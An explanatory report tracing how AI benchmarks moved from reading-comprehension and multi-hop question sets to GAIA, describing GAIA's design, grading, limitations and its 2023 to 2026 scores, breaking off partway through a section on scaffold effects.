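# How tests of AI agents moved from GAIA's short-answer questions to interactive tasks

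## What did benchmarks test before GAIA?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems on the same work. Until the early 2020s, the usual benchmark for a language system was a long list of questions with short reference answers. Researchers now also test programs that use a language model to browse websites, run code, change database records and deal with users. The 466 questions in *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) share features with both kinds of test, since an assistant normally needs tools and several steps to answer each one but is scored on a single short answer. Much of GAIA's design responds to earlier benchmarks.

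### Terms

An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools, see the results and decide what to do next. A tool is any function outside the model that it can call, such as a search engine, a calculator or a command that cancels a booking. The scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the program around the model that supplies the prompts and tools and runs the loop. A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task, and a trajectory is the full record of the messages, tool calls and results in that trial.

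The grader is the code, model or person that decides whether a trial succeeded. The simplest grader uses exact match, which gives credit only if the final answer and a reference answer are identical after light normalisation, such as lowercasing. Grading an agent can go wrong in ways that have little to do with the model. For example, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a task whose instructions omit a file path that the grader relies on, so the test measures guesswork.

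A static benchmark has fixed questions and reference answers, and nothing the agent does changes the material. An agent may search the web during such a test, but searching doesn't change the web. An interactive environment is a website, computer, set of apps or simulated user that responds to the agent's actions and can change as a result, so an early mistake can spoil a later step.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time through contamination and saturation. Contamination means that the model has had access to the answers, either in its training data or through a search during the test. Saturation means that scores no longer separate the best systems, and it can happen quickly. Mialon and colleagues note that models passed the human score on GLUE, a 2018 suite of language-understanding tests, within a year.

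### From a supplied passage to a search

The scores in the rest of this section belong to the models of their day and are of historical interest only.

In 2016 the standard test was reading comprehension. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has 107,785 questions that crowdworkers wrote about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. The system receives a question and its paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of text in that paragraph. Exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, became the standard scores. If the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough", exact match gives zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Both scores ignore articles, so two of the four returned words are right (precision 0.5), both reference words are present (recall 1), and F1 is about 0.67. On the test set, people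 scored 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1, while the best model in the paper, a logistic regression, scored 40.4% and 51.0%. When Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues reviewed the field in *Natural Questions* a few years later, systems already outscored humans on SQuAD.

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them, and often borrowed its wording. Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski et al.) instead used queries that several people had typed into Google. An annotator then looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and found a short answer or a yes or no in only 36% of cases. In its original form, Natural Questions gives the system both the question and the whole Wikipedia page. The system has more to read than in SQuAD, and the answer may be missing, but it doesn't have to search for the page.

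Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, gave the system no page to read. They kept only the questions with answers of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and made the system find the evidence among more than 13 million blocks of text from English Wikipedia. They did the same with four other datasets. People who know the answer tend to leave hints in the question, and on datasets written that way, such as SQuAD, an old keyword-matching method retrieved the evidence as well as any other. When the askers did not know the answer, a retriever trained for the task beat keyword matching by 6 to 19 points of exact match.

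The best-known method for this open setting is retrieval-augmented generation, which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, built from two trained parts. A retriever turns the question x into a vector and picks out the passages z whose vectors lie closest to it, from 21 million Wikipedia chunks of 100 words each. A generator then writes the answer y from the question and a passage. The system weighs each passage's answer by how relevant the retriever found that passage:

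p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top few passages.

On the open version of Natural Questions, this method scored 44.5% by exact match, against 36.6% for the best model that answered without retrieving passages. It also correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer, because the generator could use what it had learned in training.

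As the formula shows, retrieval depends only on the question. The system cannot find a name in a retrieved passage and then search for that name, as some questions require. It has a retriever but no loop, so it is not an agent in the sense above.

### Two hops

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining facts from two or more sources. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains 112,779 question-answer pairs designed to require this. For most of them, the team followed a hyperlink from the opening paragraph of one Wikipedia article to another article, showed a crowdworker both opening paragraphs, and asked for a question that required both. The rest are comparison questions, such as whether two rock bands have the same number of members.

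One question is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The first hop is to the paragraph about the Diamond Head Classic, a college basketball tournament, which lists Buddy Hield as the most valuable player. The second is to the paragraph about Hield, which lists his team as the Sacramento Kings. Hield is the bridge entity because the question doesn't name him, and he must be identified before his team can be looked up. The reference answer depends on the date, since players change teams and the questions are based on a copy of Wikipedia from October 2017.

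HotpotQA comes in two settings. In the distractor setting, the system receives the two paragraphs that the crowdworker saw (the "gold" paragraphs) and eight others found by a keyword search. In the full-wiki setting, it must search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. The first model that Yang and colleagues tried scored 59.0 F1 with distractors and 34.4 on the full wiki, while a crowdworker scored 91.4. Almost all of the drop came from bridge questions, which name only one of the two things to look up. The model's score on these fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on the development set, while its score on comparison questions, which name both, fell by only about four points.

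### Why one hop was often enough

Yang and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and judged that about 6% could be answered from just one paragraph. Within a year, two groups had reason to doubt that figure.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that scores each sentence separately and so cannot connect one sentence to another. It still picked a sentence containing the answer for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for random picks. They caution that this result may overstate the model's ability, because a sentence sometimes contains several plausible answers and picking the sentence does not identify the right one.

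Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) provided stronger evidence in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, because their model had to produce the answer itself. It read each of the ten paragraphs separately and returned the answer from the paragraph it was most confident about. It scored 67.1 F1, when the best entry on the public leaderboard had 69.8. They also gave graduate students 200 bridge questions with one of the two gold paragraphs withheld. The students scored 82.1 F1, compared with 87.4 for others who saw all the paragraphs.

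How can half the evidence be nearly enough? One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain Congolese reserve protects. The intended route runs from the reserve to the bonobo and from the bonobo to its old name, the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so a reader can skip the reserve altogether and look for a former name there. When Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand, only 27 needed both hops. In 35 the distractors were too weak, as with the bonobo. Another 26 contained more clues than anyone needed, and 8 had never been two-step questions at all. (The remaining 4 had faulty answers.)

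These counts do not flatly contradict the estimate of 6%, because they depend on the ten paragraphs supplied with each question. The 35 questions with weak distractors might well need two hops if the reader had to search all of Wikipedia. The single-paragraph model did fall to about 38 F1 in that setting, though the authors attributed much of the drop to poor retrieval. Another 34 of the 100 bridge questions could be answered in one hop whatever the distractors. Comparison questions were a better test of multi-hop reasoning, and the model did little better than chance on those that needed two facts.

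One obvious fix was to use harder distractors. When Min and colleagues chose new ones that were likely to mislead their own model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they retrained the model on similar distractors, its score rose to 60.1.

### Building questions that need every step

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem in terms of probability. If a model answers each step correctly with probability p, its chance of answering a k-step question by working through every step is at most pᵏ. If it skips to the last step, it succeeds with some probability r, which does not shrink as k grows. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.5, working through every step is more likely to succeed than the shortcut for two steps (0.64) and slightly more likely for three (0.51), but less likely for four (0.41). Adding steps therefore favors the shortcut, and the only remedy is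 to reduce r below pᵏ.

So they built questions by joining single-hop questions from five existing datasets. For example, the answer to "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is Sam Nujoma, and another question asks who succeeded Sam Nujoma. Joined, they become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Before accepting a pair, the team blanked out the linking name and gave a trained model the rest of the second question ("Who succeeded ___?") along with a set of paragraphs. If the model could still find the answer, it didn't need the answer to the first question, so the team discarded the pair. A similar filter removed pairs whose first question the model could answer without any text. Each surviving question came with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them were paragraphs that answer other questions in the pool, so a model can't identify them by their style. The team also divided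 the data so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appears in the test set.

MuSiQue contains 24,814 questions of two to four hops. A model restricted to one paragraph scored 64.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. It would have scored 59.2 without the blanking filter and 85.1 with an ordinary random split between training and test data, so much of the apparent reasoning on a careless split is memory. Because a score of 32.0 still leaves considerable room for shortcuts, MuSiQue has a second version that pairs each question with an unanswerable twin and gives credit only to a system that can tell the two apart. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on that version.

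Researchers still use HotpotQA and MuSiQue. *KGCaRe* (2026) reports results on 500 HotpotQA questions, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports results on 2,417 MuSiQue questions, with the paragraphs supplied and exact match as the score.

### ReAct and the first agent benchmarks

All of these systems answered in one pass or through a pipeline their designers had fixed in advance. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) let the model choose its own next step. They used a handful of worked examples to prompt PaLM-540B, a large Google model, to work in a repeating cycle of thought (reasoning in plain language), action and observation (whatever the action returned). For HotpotQA, they withheld the paragraphs and allowed three actions: search for a Wikipedia page and see its first five sentences, look up a string on that page, or finish with an answer.

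On the question about Hield, such a loop would search for the tournament, look up "MVP" on the page if the opening did not name the player, note that he is Hield, search for Hield, read off the team and finish. The loop gets its second search term from what it found on the tournament page, which retrieval-augmented generation could not do.

ReAct got 27.4% of HotpotQA answers exactly right, slightly below the 29.4% the same model scored by writing out its reasoning without access to Wikipedia. The model's best score, 35.1%, came from combining ReAct with a majority vote over many attempts without Wikipedia. Specially trained systems reached 67.5%. The errors were more informative than the scores. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47% were reasoning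 errors, including loops in which the model repeated the same thought and action, and 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but was marked wrong because it did not match the reference string.

They then ran the same kind of loop on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. With one or two examples in the prompt, ReAct had a success rate 34 percentage points higher on ALFWorld and 10 points higher on WebShop than systems trained on thousands of tasks. The agent's design hardly changed between HotpotQA and ALFWorld, but the tests made different demands. In HotpotQA, the agent's searches don't change Wikipedia, and the grader checks only the final string. In ALFWorld, the agent has to keep track of where things are. An agent that acted without writing down thoughts failed to register that a sink held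 no pepper shaker and kept trying actions that could not work.

By 2023 several teams were building benchmarks for models with tools. Mialon and colleagues reviewed these benchmarks while arguing for their own, GAIA, so their account is a competitor's. They said ToolQA combined existing datasets with human annotations. They objected that models might have seen the material in training, and that a correct answer did not prove the model had used a tool. API-Bank tested how well a model could call APIs, the commands one program uses to call another, from a pool it was given. AgentBench was broader and tested how well a model could carry out users' requests in several closed environments, from a Unix command line to a shopping interface.

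GAIA criticized API-Bank and AgentBench because a model might do well on them by learning their particular commands, without getting any better at finding things out in the world. That concern is reasonable for any closed environment, though a closed environment also lets an agent buy, delete or overwrite things without doing harm. GAIA instead sent assistants to the open web with whatever tools they had, and required only clicking and reading there.

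## How does GAIA work, and why was it built that way?

In 2023, the usual way to make benchmarks harder was to choose tasks that people find harder, such as law exams, advanced science problems or writing a whole book. Mialon and colleagues, who worked at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, built GAIA because they disagreed with this approach. They argued that a task can be difficult for people but not for a language model. One of their examples was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reportedly scored 86.4% on it, compared with 34.5% for people without specialist knowledge and an estimated 89.8% for experts.

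Harder tasks are also harder to grade. Few people can check an advanced proof, and a task such as writing a book has no reference answer. A second model can do the grading, but it ought to be stronger than the model it grades, and no stronger model exists when the best one is being tested. Models used as judges also have biases, such as favoring whichever answer they see first.

Mialon and colleagues therefore proposed tasks that are easy to understand but require many accurate steps. They compared these tasks to proof of work, a technique that computer scientists proposed in the 1990s to deter junk email. The sender's computer must solve a puzzle that takes many attempts, and the recipient can check the solution almost instantly. In GAIA, the agent must search, read and calculate to find an answer, but checking it only requires comparing two short strings.

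The analogy to proof of work is loose, because a proof-of-work puzzle has no known shortcut, while a model may have learned some of the steps to a GAIA answer in training. The recipient of a proof of work can also check a solution without knowing it beforehand. GAIA's grader needs a reference answer that a person has already worked out, so writing a question takes a lot of work even though grading the answer is easy.

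Errors accumulate over many steps, as they do in multi-hop questions. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish only 36% of twenty-step tasks. People make mistakes too, but they often notice that they are on the wrong page and go back. Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4 with tools sometimes backtrack or rewrite a search that had returned nothing useful.

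They also made the much larger claim that artificial general intelligence depends on a system being as robust as the average person on questions like these. The paper's version at the 2024 machine learning conference ICLR is a little more careful. It calls any system that solves GAIA "de facto an excellent AI assistant" but adds that researchers still have to agree on what would make an assistant truly general.

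### The four design principles

Mialon and colleagues wanted real-world questions that are simple in concept, though perhaps tedious, and varied enough that no specialist skill gives much of an advantage. Most of the questions involve finding information in several places, including attached documents and "the open and changing web", and then transforming it.

GAIA was also built to give results that people could interpret. It is small and its tasks are simple, so a user can read an assistant's trajectory and see where it went wrong. For example, one question asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial on acne. The trajectory should show the assistant finding the trial on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and copying the number, 90.

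The third aim was to make the questions hard to answer from memory. Annotators had to make sure that the answer to each question did not appear in plain text on the internet, so a model could not simply have read it during training. Multiple-choice tests are weaker here, because a model can reason badly and still pick the right letter. Mialon and colleagues accepted that answers might leak anyway, and suggested writing new questions if that happened.

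The fourth principle was ease of use. A researcher gives the assistant the question and any attached file, without worked examples, and a program compares its answer with the reference answer. Scores on many other benchmarks depend on the number and wording of the examples in the prompt, and Mialon and colleagues wanted to avoid that.

### The questions and their levels

The team published 166 of the 466 questions with answers, for developers to practice on, and the other 300 without answers, for a public leaderboard. The questions cover everyday tasks, science and general knowledge. Some come with a file, most often a spreadsheet, an image or a PDF, but there are also audio recordings and a video.

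The annotators recorded which tools they used, and the team grouped these into broad abilities. Web browsing was needed for 355 questions, coding or calculation for 154, handling images, sound or video for 138, and reading various file types for 129. A question can require several of these abilities. Another 32 needed only what a language model could already do without tools. These figures describe how people solved the questions, and an assistant may solve them differently.

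The three levels also come from the annotators' records:

- Level 1 (146 questions) generally needs no tools, or one tool and at most five steps.
- Level 2 (245 questions) generally needs five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- Level 3 (75 questions) may need any number of steps and tools.

The boundaries between levels are rough. The acne question is the paper's example of Level 1, yet its annotator listed eight steps, from searching for "nih" to scrolling down to the enrollment figure. A step has no natural unit, so another annotator might have counted four. Even so, questions with more steps tended to take people longer to answer. The link between time and the number of different tools was less clear.

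### Writing and checking a question

The GAIA team wrote a first batch of questions and gave them as examples to paid annotators from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. Each new question had to rest on a source that was unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia. For Levels 2 and 3, the instructions recommended combining sources. The answer had to be a number or a few words, and it could not change over time. The team later excluded websites that disallow bots.

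Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 drafts, both agreed with the original answer on 55%, only one agreed on 27%, and neither agreed on 18%. If one annotator disagreed because of a clear mistake, the team still counted the question as valid. That made 68% of the drafts valid without changes, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. The final set has 466 questions.

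Drafts of the hardest questions failed validation most often. At Level 1, 75% of drafts were valid, compared with only 47% at Level 3. Each extra source or step is another point where two careful people can reach different answers. Mialon and colleagues estimate that each question took about two hours of annotators' time, including checks and repairs, or more than 900 hours for the whole set.

The human score of 92% comes from the same exercise and is the share of the checkers' answers that were correct on valid questions. A question was valid only if at least one of its two checkers agreed with the original answer, so the score could not have fallen below 50%. If both checkers made a mistake on a sound question, it would probably have counted as faulty and their mistakes would have been left out of the score. Across all 623 drafts, about 68% of the checkers' answers matched the original,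 but that figure is too low as a human score because many of the drafts were ambiguous. The annotators were also not quite average people, since all were based in the US and most or all had a degree (61% a bachelor's, 26% a master's and 17% a PhD, by the paper's figures).

### How the grader works

Before every question, the assistant gets a standard instruction to report its thoughts and then give a final answer in a set form. The answer may be a number, a few words or a comma-separated list. Numbers should have no commas or units, and words should have no articles or abbreviations, unless otherwise specified.

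A program then compares the final answer with the reference. Mialon and colleagues call this "quasi exact match", because the program first normalises both answers according to their type. In one of their examples, GPT-4 added up a restaurant chain's food sales from a spreadsheet and answered "$89706.00", which counted as correct because the reference was 89706.00. In another, "Orange, White" matched "orange, white".

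GAIA gives no partial credit. Mialon and colleagues defended this by arguing that an assistant needs a person to watch it unless it is always right, so even 99% accuracy is not enough. This reasoning suits a finished product better than a research tool, because an agent that gets nine steps right and the tenth wrong scores the same as one that never starts. The score can therefore stay at zero while agents improve.

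### A Level 3 question, step by step

The paper's example of a Level 3 question begins with NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006. Two astronauts are visible in it, and one looks much smaller than the other. The question asks which member of the smaller astronaut's NASA group had spent the least time in space as of August 2023, and how many minutes he had spent there. It excludes anyone who never went to space. A person might solve it like this:

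1. Identify the smaller astronaut. According to NASA's caption, reprinted in Astronomy Picture of the Day's *Index* of astronaut pictures, Charles "Pete" Conrad photographed Alan Bean on the Moon during Apollo 12, and Conrad's reflection appears in Bean's helmet. The small figure is Conrad.
2. Find his group. NASA selected Conrad in 1962 as one of the nine members of Astronaut Group 2.
3. Compare the members' time in space. Elliot See died in a plane crash before he could fly in space, so he is excluded. Ed White flew once, on Gemini 4, for 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. Neil Armstrong has the next-lowest total, at more than eight days.
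4. Convert White's time to minutes: 4 × 1,440 + 60 + 56 = 5,876.
5. Write the answer in the required form: "White; 5876".

None of these steps is hard, and the caption makes it unnecessary to interpret the photograph. But an early mistake carries through every later step. An agent that mistakes Bean for the smaller astronaut will look up Group 3, which Bean joined in 1963. It can then carry out every remaining step perfectly and still report the wrong man, with no sign along the way that it made a mistake.

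The question is worded awkwardly to rule out other answers. Without the clause excluding astronauts who never flew, the answer could reasonably be See, with zero minutes. The date keeps the answer fixed in the unlikely event that a surviving member of the group flies again. The rounding rule specifies how to handle seconds.

In the November 2023 version of the paper, Mialon and colleagues also asked for commas as thousands separators, but their reference answer was "5876". An assistant that followed the instruction would have written "5,876" and could have been marked wrong under a strict comparison. The version presented at ICLR omits the instruction.

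### The 2023 results

The scores in this table are percentages from Mialon and colleagues. The last column is the average across levels, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, no tools | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| AutoGPT, running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 5 |
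| GPT-4, no tools | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 | 4 |
| First page of search results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

People took about 7 minutes per question on average at Level 1 and about 18 at Level 3. GPT-4 with plugins took less than a minute per question at Levels 1 and 2, but its answers were usually wrong.

In GAIA's best-known comparison, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%, but the GPT-4 score depended on researchers choosing its tools. Plugins were add-ons that gave ChatGPT abilities such as browsing or calculation, and at the time users had to select them by hand. For each question, the researchers either switched on a mode for running code and reading files or picked up to three plugins they guessed would help most. They called the result an "oracle" estimate of what GPT-4 might do if it could choose from a stable set of tools by itself. The result was also hard to reproduce because plugins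 kept changing or disappearing from the store. OpenAI withdrew its own browsing tool for a while because it could get around paywalls.

The 15% score therefore reflects both GPT-4's work and a researcher's help. AutoGPT, a program that runs GPT-4 in a loop and lets it choose its own tools, was the only system in the table that fits this report's definition of an agent, and it solved about 5%. At Level 2, it did worse than GPT-4 without tools. The authors suspected that the way AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 was partly to blame. They also called its Level 1 result disappointing compared with plain GPT-4, but their table shows AutoGPT ahead at that level, 14.4% to 9.1%.

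The bottom row shows whether the questions followed the rule that answers should not be easy to find. The researchers typed each question into a search engine and checked whether a person could work out the answer from the first page of results. This was possible for about one Level 1 question in fourteen and for none at the higher levels, so the annotators had mostly kept to the rule.

GAIA was less successful at making tools necessary. Without web access, GPT-4 still answered some of the questions for which people had needed a browser, mainly because it had memorized the facts it had to combine. Even if the final answer isn't on the internet, the intermediate facts can be in the training data. In the astronaut question, for instance, Conrad's group and the length of White's flight are both in standard reference works, so a model may have learned them in training and have little left to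 look up.

### What the design gives up

#### Natural questions

A question worded to allow only one correct answer rarely sounds like something a person would ask. *OWL* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its agent system with a GAIA question that starts from the Latin root of "gimlie", a word in Yola, an extinct language of Ireland. The agent must find a Spanish word spelled the same as that root, look it up in the online Collins dictionary, find the example sentence from 1994, and translate the title of that sentence's source with Google. The question is a good test of whether an agent can follow a series of steps.

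Mialon and colleagues admitted that such details seem unnatural. They noted that a real user would ask something vaguer, and that a good assistant would cite its sources or pick the most trustworthy one. They left that out because it is difficult to grade objectively, so GAIA gives no credit for handling a vague request well.

The details don't always remove the ambiguity. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces a question that asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at its closest, at his record pace. The question names the Wikipedia page to use for the distance, about 356,400 km. Kipchoge has run an official record of 2:01:09 and an unofficial 1:59:40, but both times lead to the same answer of 17,000 hours after rounding. The answer format is less clear. "How many thousand hours"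 calls for 17, while the instructions to round to the nearest 1000 hours and leave out commas suggest 17000, and a grader that compares strings or numbers can accept only one of them.

#### The trajectory

GAIA does not grade how an assistant reaches its answer. Mialon and colleagues explained that many routes can lead to the same answer, and they saw no simple way to grade them. They suggested that people or models might grade the routes later, using the reference answer to help.

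This omission weakens two of the design principles. The GAIA paper argues that the benchmark is interpretable because a user can follow the assistant's trajectory, and that it resists memorisation partly because anyone can check whether the assistant did the work. But someone has to carry out those checks, because a lucky guess or a remembered answer raises the score as much as a properly worked one. In 2023 the checks were not always possible, since OpenAI's API did not provide a detailed log of tool calls.

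The score also covers the whole system, so it cannot show whether the language model, the browser tool or the program that reads images caused a failure. Mialon and colleagues chose this design because they expected future models to do the work of many of these tools themselves, which would have made a benchmark built around separate parts out of date.

#### Actions

On the web, GAIA requires an assistant only to click and read, not to upload a file, post a comment or book a meeting. Mialon and colleagues left these actions out because hundreds of test runs would fill real websites with spam, and they pointed researchers to closed environments such as AgentBench instead. An assistant with a perfect score might therefore still book the wrong meeting or book the same one twice.

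#### Size and language

GAIA's questions were carefully checked, but a set this small gives less precise scores. If an agent solves half of the 75 Level 3 questions, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 75), or about 6 percentage points, so two agents whose Level 3 scores differ by 10 points may be equally good. The standard error is just over 2 points for an agent that solves half of all 466 questions.

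All the questions are in standard English, and many depend on English web pages. Mialon and colleagues called this a big limitation. They said GAIA cannot show whether an assistant is useful to people who do not speak English (by their estimate, 80% of the world's population) or on the non-English web (about half of the total).

### Is GAIA a static test of factual retrieval?

Later writers often describe GAIA as static, or as a test of retrieval. El Filali and Bedar write that it "was about retrieval", in contrast to its 2025 successor Gaia2, in which agents operate a simulated phone. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lists GAIA among the "static setups" that evaluate only final outcomes. Mialon and Thomas Scialom worked on both papers, so this criticism comes partly from GAIA's own team.

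The original paper is less definite about whether GAIA is static. Under the heading "Static versus dynamic benchmarks", Mialon and colleagues compare GAIA's fixed set of questions with MMLU's and call static benchmarks "broken benchmarks in the making". They hoped to replace faulty questions every year. Elsewhere they contrast static benchmarks with ones that decay because they rely on the real world, and they expected GAIA to decay this way as web pages disappeared.

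Part of the disagreement is about what "static" means. Froger and colleagues also call SWE-bench static, although its agents edit code to fix software bugs. They object that the environment changes only when the agent acts and that the grader checks only the end result. By this report's definition, SWE-bench is interactive because the agent changes the code. GAIA is static by either definition, since an agent changes neither the questions nor the web pages it reads.

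A web page that a GAIA question relies on may be edited or taken down after the question is written and before an agent tries it. Mialon and colleagues reduced this risk by naming dates or page versions and choosing lasting sources, and they reported that the benchmark was robust in practice. But they could hardly have known that in 2023, when the questions were new. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) later cited GAIA as an example of how the constantly changing web makes evaluations hard to reproduce.

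Live search results also affect repeated trials. Mialon and colleagues argued that GAIA is robust to the randomness in a model's output because each question has one correct answer. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, however, uses GAIA as a test case because an agent may be right in one run and wrong in the next. The second view is more convincing. Having one correct answer means that harmless differences in wording rarely affect the grade, but it does not ensure that an agent finds the answer every time. Two runs may turn up different pages, and a different page early in a run can change the steps that follow.

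GAIA is still not an interactive environment. Web pages can change during its use, but the designers tried to prevent this, and the grader gives no credit for coping with it.

"Static" describes GAIA better than "retrieval" does, because about a quarter of the questions, 111 of 466, did not require the annotators to browse. Adding up a column of food sales is calculation, even if the agent first has to open the spreadsheet. One Level 1 question, a logic puzzle about which piece is missing from a Rubik's cube, requires no retrieval. GPT-4 answered red and yellow, but the clues account for every two-colored piece except the green and white one. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page on GAIA describes the benchmark more fully as question answering that requires several steps of reasoning, tool use, browsing and work with files.

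*ARE*, the paper that introduced Gaia2, states the difference more exactly by dividing an agent's actions into reads, which only look something up, and writes, which change something. It describes a GAIA task as having exactly one correct write, which is sending the user the final answer. El Filali and Bedar use "read-only" for benchmarks such as MMLU, and the term also suits GAIA better than "retrieval" does. A GAIA agent may read a dozen pages, run code and correct its own mistakes, but it never has to change a record, and the grader would not detect any damage it did.

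## What does a GAIA score show today?

The best GAIA score rose from about 15% in 2023 to 93% in June 2026, slightly above the 92% that Mialon and colleagues reported for people. The 93% is for the private test questions. Most research papers use the public validation questions, where the better single-attempt scores in 2026 are between about 73% and 81%. According to a July 2026 audit, about a sixth of those questions are faulty.

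### How many questions are in each set?

The GAIA paper described 166 public questions and 300 private ones, but people who use the data count 165 and 301. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, give the number of public (validation) questions at each level. The software company CustomGPT.ai does the same for the private (test) questions in *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). Added together, these counts match the GAIA paper's totals at every level, so 165 and 301 must be right.

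| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation (public answers) | 53 | 86 | 26 | 165 |
| Test (private answers) | 93 | 159 | 49 | 301 |
| Both | 146 | 245 | 75 | 466 |

Some papers use a smaller set of 103 text-only validation questions. *ReThinker* (2026) lists 39 at Level 1, 52 at Level 2 and 12 at Level 3, so Level 3 makes up 12% of this subset, compared with 16% of the full validation set. Scores on the two sets are not directly comparable, but *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reports results for its own agent, NIS-Agent, on all 165 questions in the same table as rivals' results on the 103, with a dagger to mark the difference.

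### From 15% to 93%

In February 2025 OpenAI announced a score of 72.57% for Deep Research, its agent for long web searches. That score came from combining 64 attempts at each question. With one attempt, Deep Research scored 67.36%, according to Steel.dev's *GAIA* leaderboard (2026), which collects published results. Red Cell Partners, an investor in a rival agent, reports in *Trase tops Hugging Face leaderboard again* that the 72.57% score was on the validation set.

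By 2026, the highest scores were on the test set. Lenovo's *Lemon Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 91.36% in February, and Steel.dev lists two systems tied at 92.36% in April. The top entry on Hugging Face's official *GAIA Leaderboard* is CustomGPT.ai's 93.36% from June.

The table below gives these scores by level, where available, along with two from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's *GAIA Benchmark* page showed a top score of 64.85% in January 2026, and *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a later top score of 74.6%. The GAIA paper did not report its 2023 results separately for the two sets.

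| System | Questions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | Not separated | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 | 92 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins, 2023 | Not separated | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 | 15 |
| Princeton's top entry, January 2026 | Validation | 71.7 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 64.9 |
| Princeton's later best | Validation | 82.1 | 72.7 | 65.4 | 74.6 |
| NIS-Agent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August 2026 | Validation | 84.9 | 83.7 | 65.4 | 81.2 |
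| Lemon Agent, February 2026 | Test | 96.8 | 89.3 | 87.8 | 91.4 |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | Test | 97.8 | 91.8 | 89.8 | 93.4 |

Two sources give Level 3 scores for CustomGPT.ai that differ by one question. The company reports 44 of 49 correct (89.80%), while Hugging Face shows 87.76%, which would be 43. Only 44 is consistent with the overall total of 281 correct answers.

CustomGPT.ai's lead over people is too small to mean much. The standard error of a 93% score on 301 questions is about 1.4 percentage points, as large as the lead. The human score also comes from a different set of questions. The company says the result does not make its system better than people in general.

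The test scores are much higher than the validation scores partly because they come from different systems. Many of the leading test entries combine models from several companies, and their developers built them with GAIA in mind. CustomGPT.ai spent five months and about $30,000 on its entry, including $7,000 to run models. A typical research paper tests one model in one scaffold and may never submit to the test set. Hugging Face also lists only the best run, which raises the test scores. The mix of levels does not explain the gap, because it is almost the same in both sets.

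A GAIA score also depends on how developers count attempts. In *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, Dastidar (2026) corrects a validation score of 77.6% that the software company Leni had reported for its own agent, which mixed single attempts with the best of several. When Dastidar regraded the stored trajectories with GAIA's official grader, the agent scored 75.2% on one attempt and 83.0% when a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. The higher figure is of little use to someone who doesn't already know which answer is right.

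### How much does the scaffold matter?

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions, having published his predictions beforehand. The models were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (from least to most capable), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scaffolds were:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools.
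- Planner–actor–rater, in which the model plays three roles. The planner writes the next steps, the actor carries them out, and the rater either accepts the answer or asks for more work.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt.

Starace ran each combination three times on all 139 validation questions in Levels 1 and 2, leaving out Level 3. He switched off the models' extended reasoning and used the official grader.

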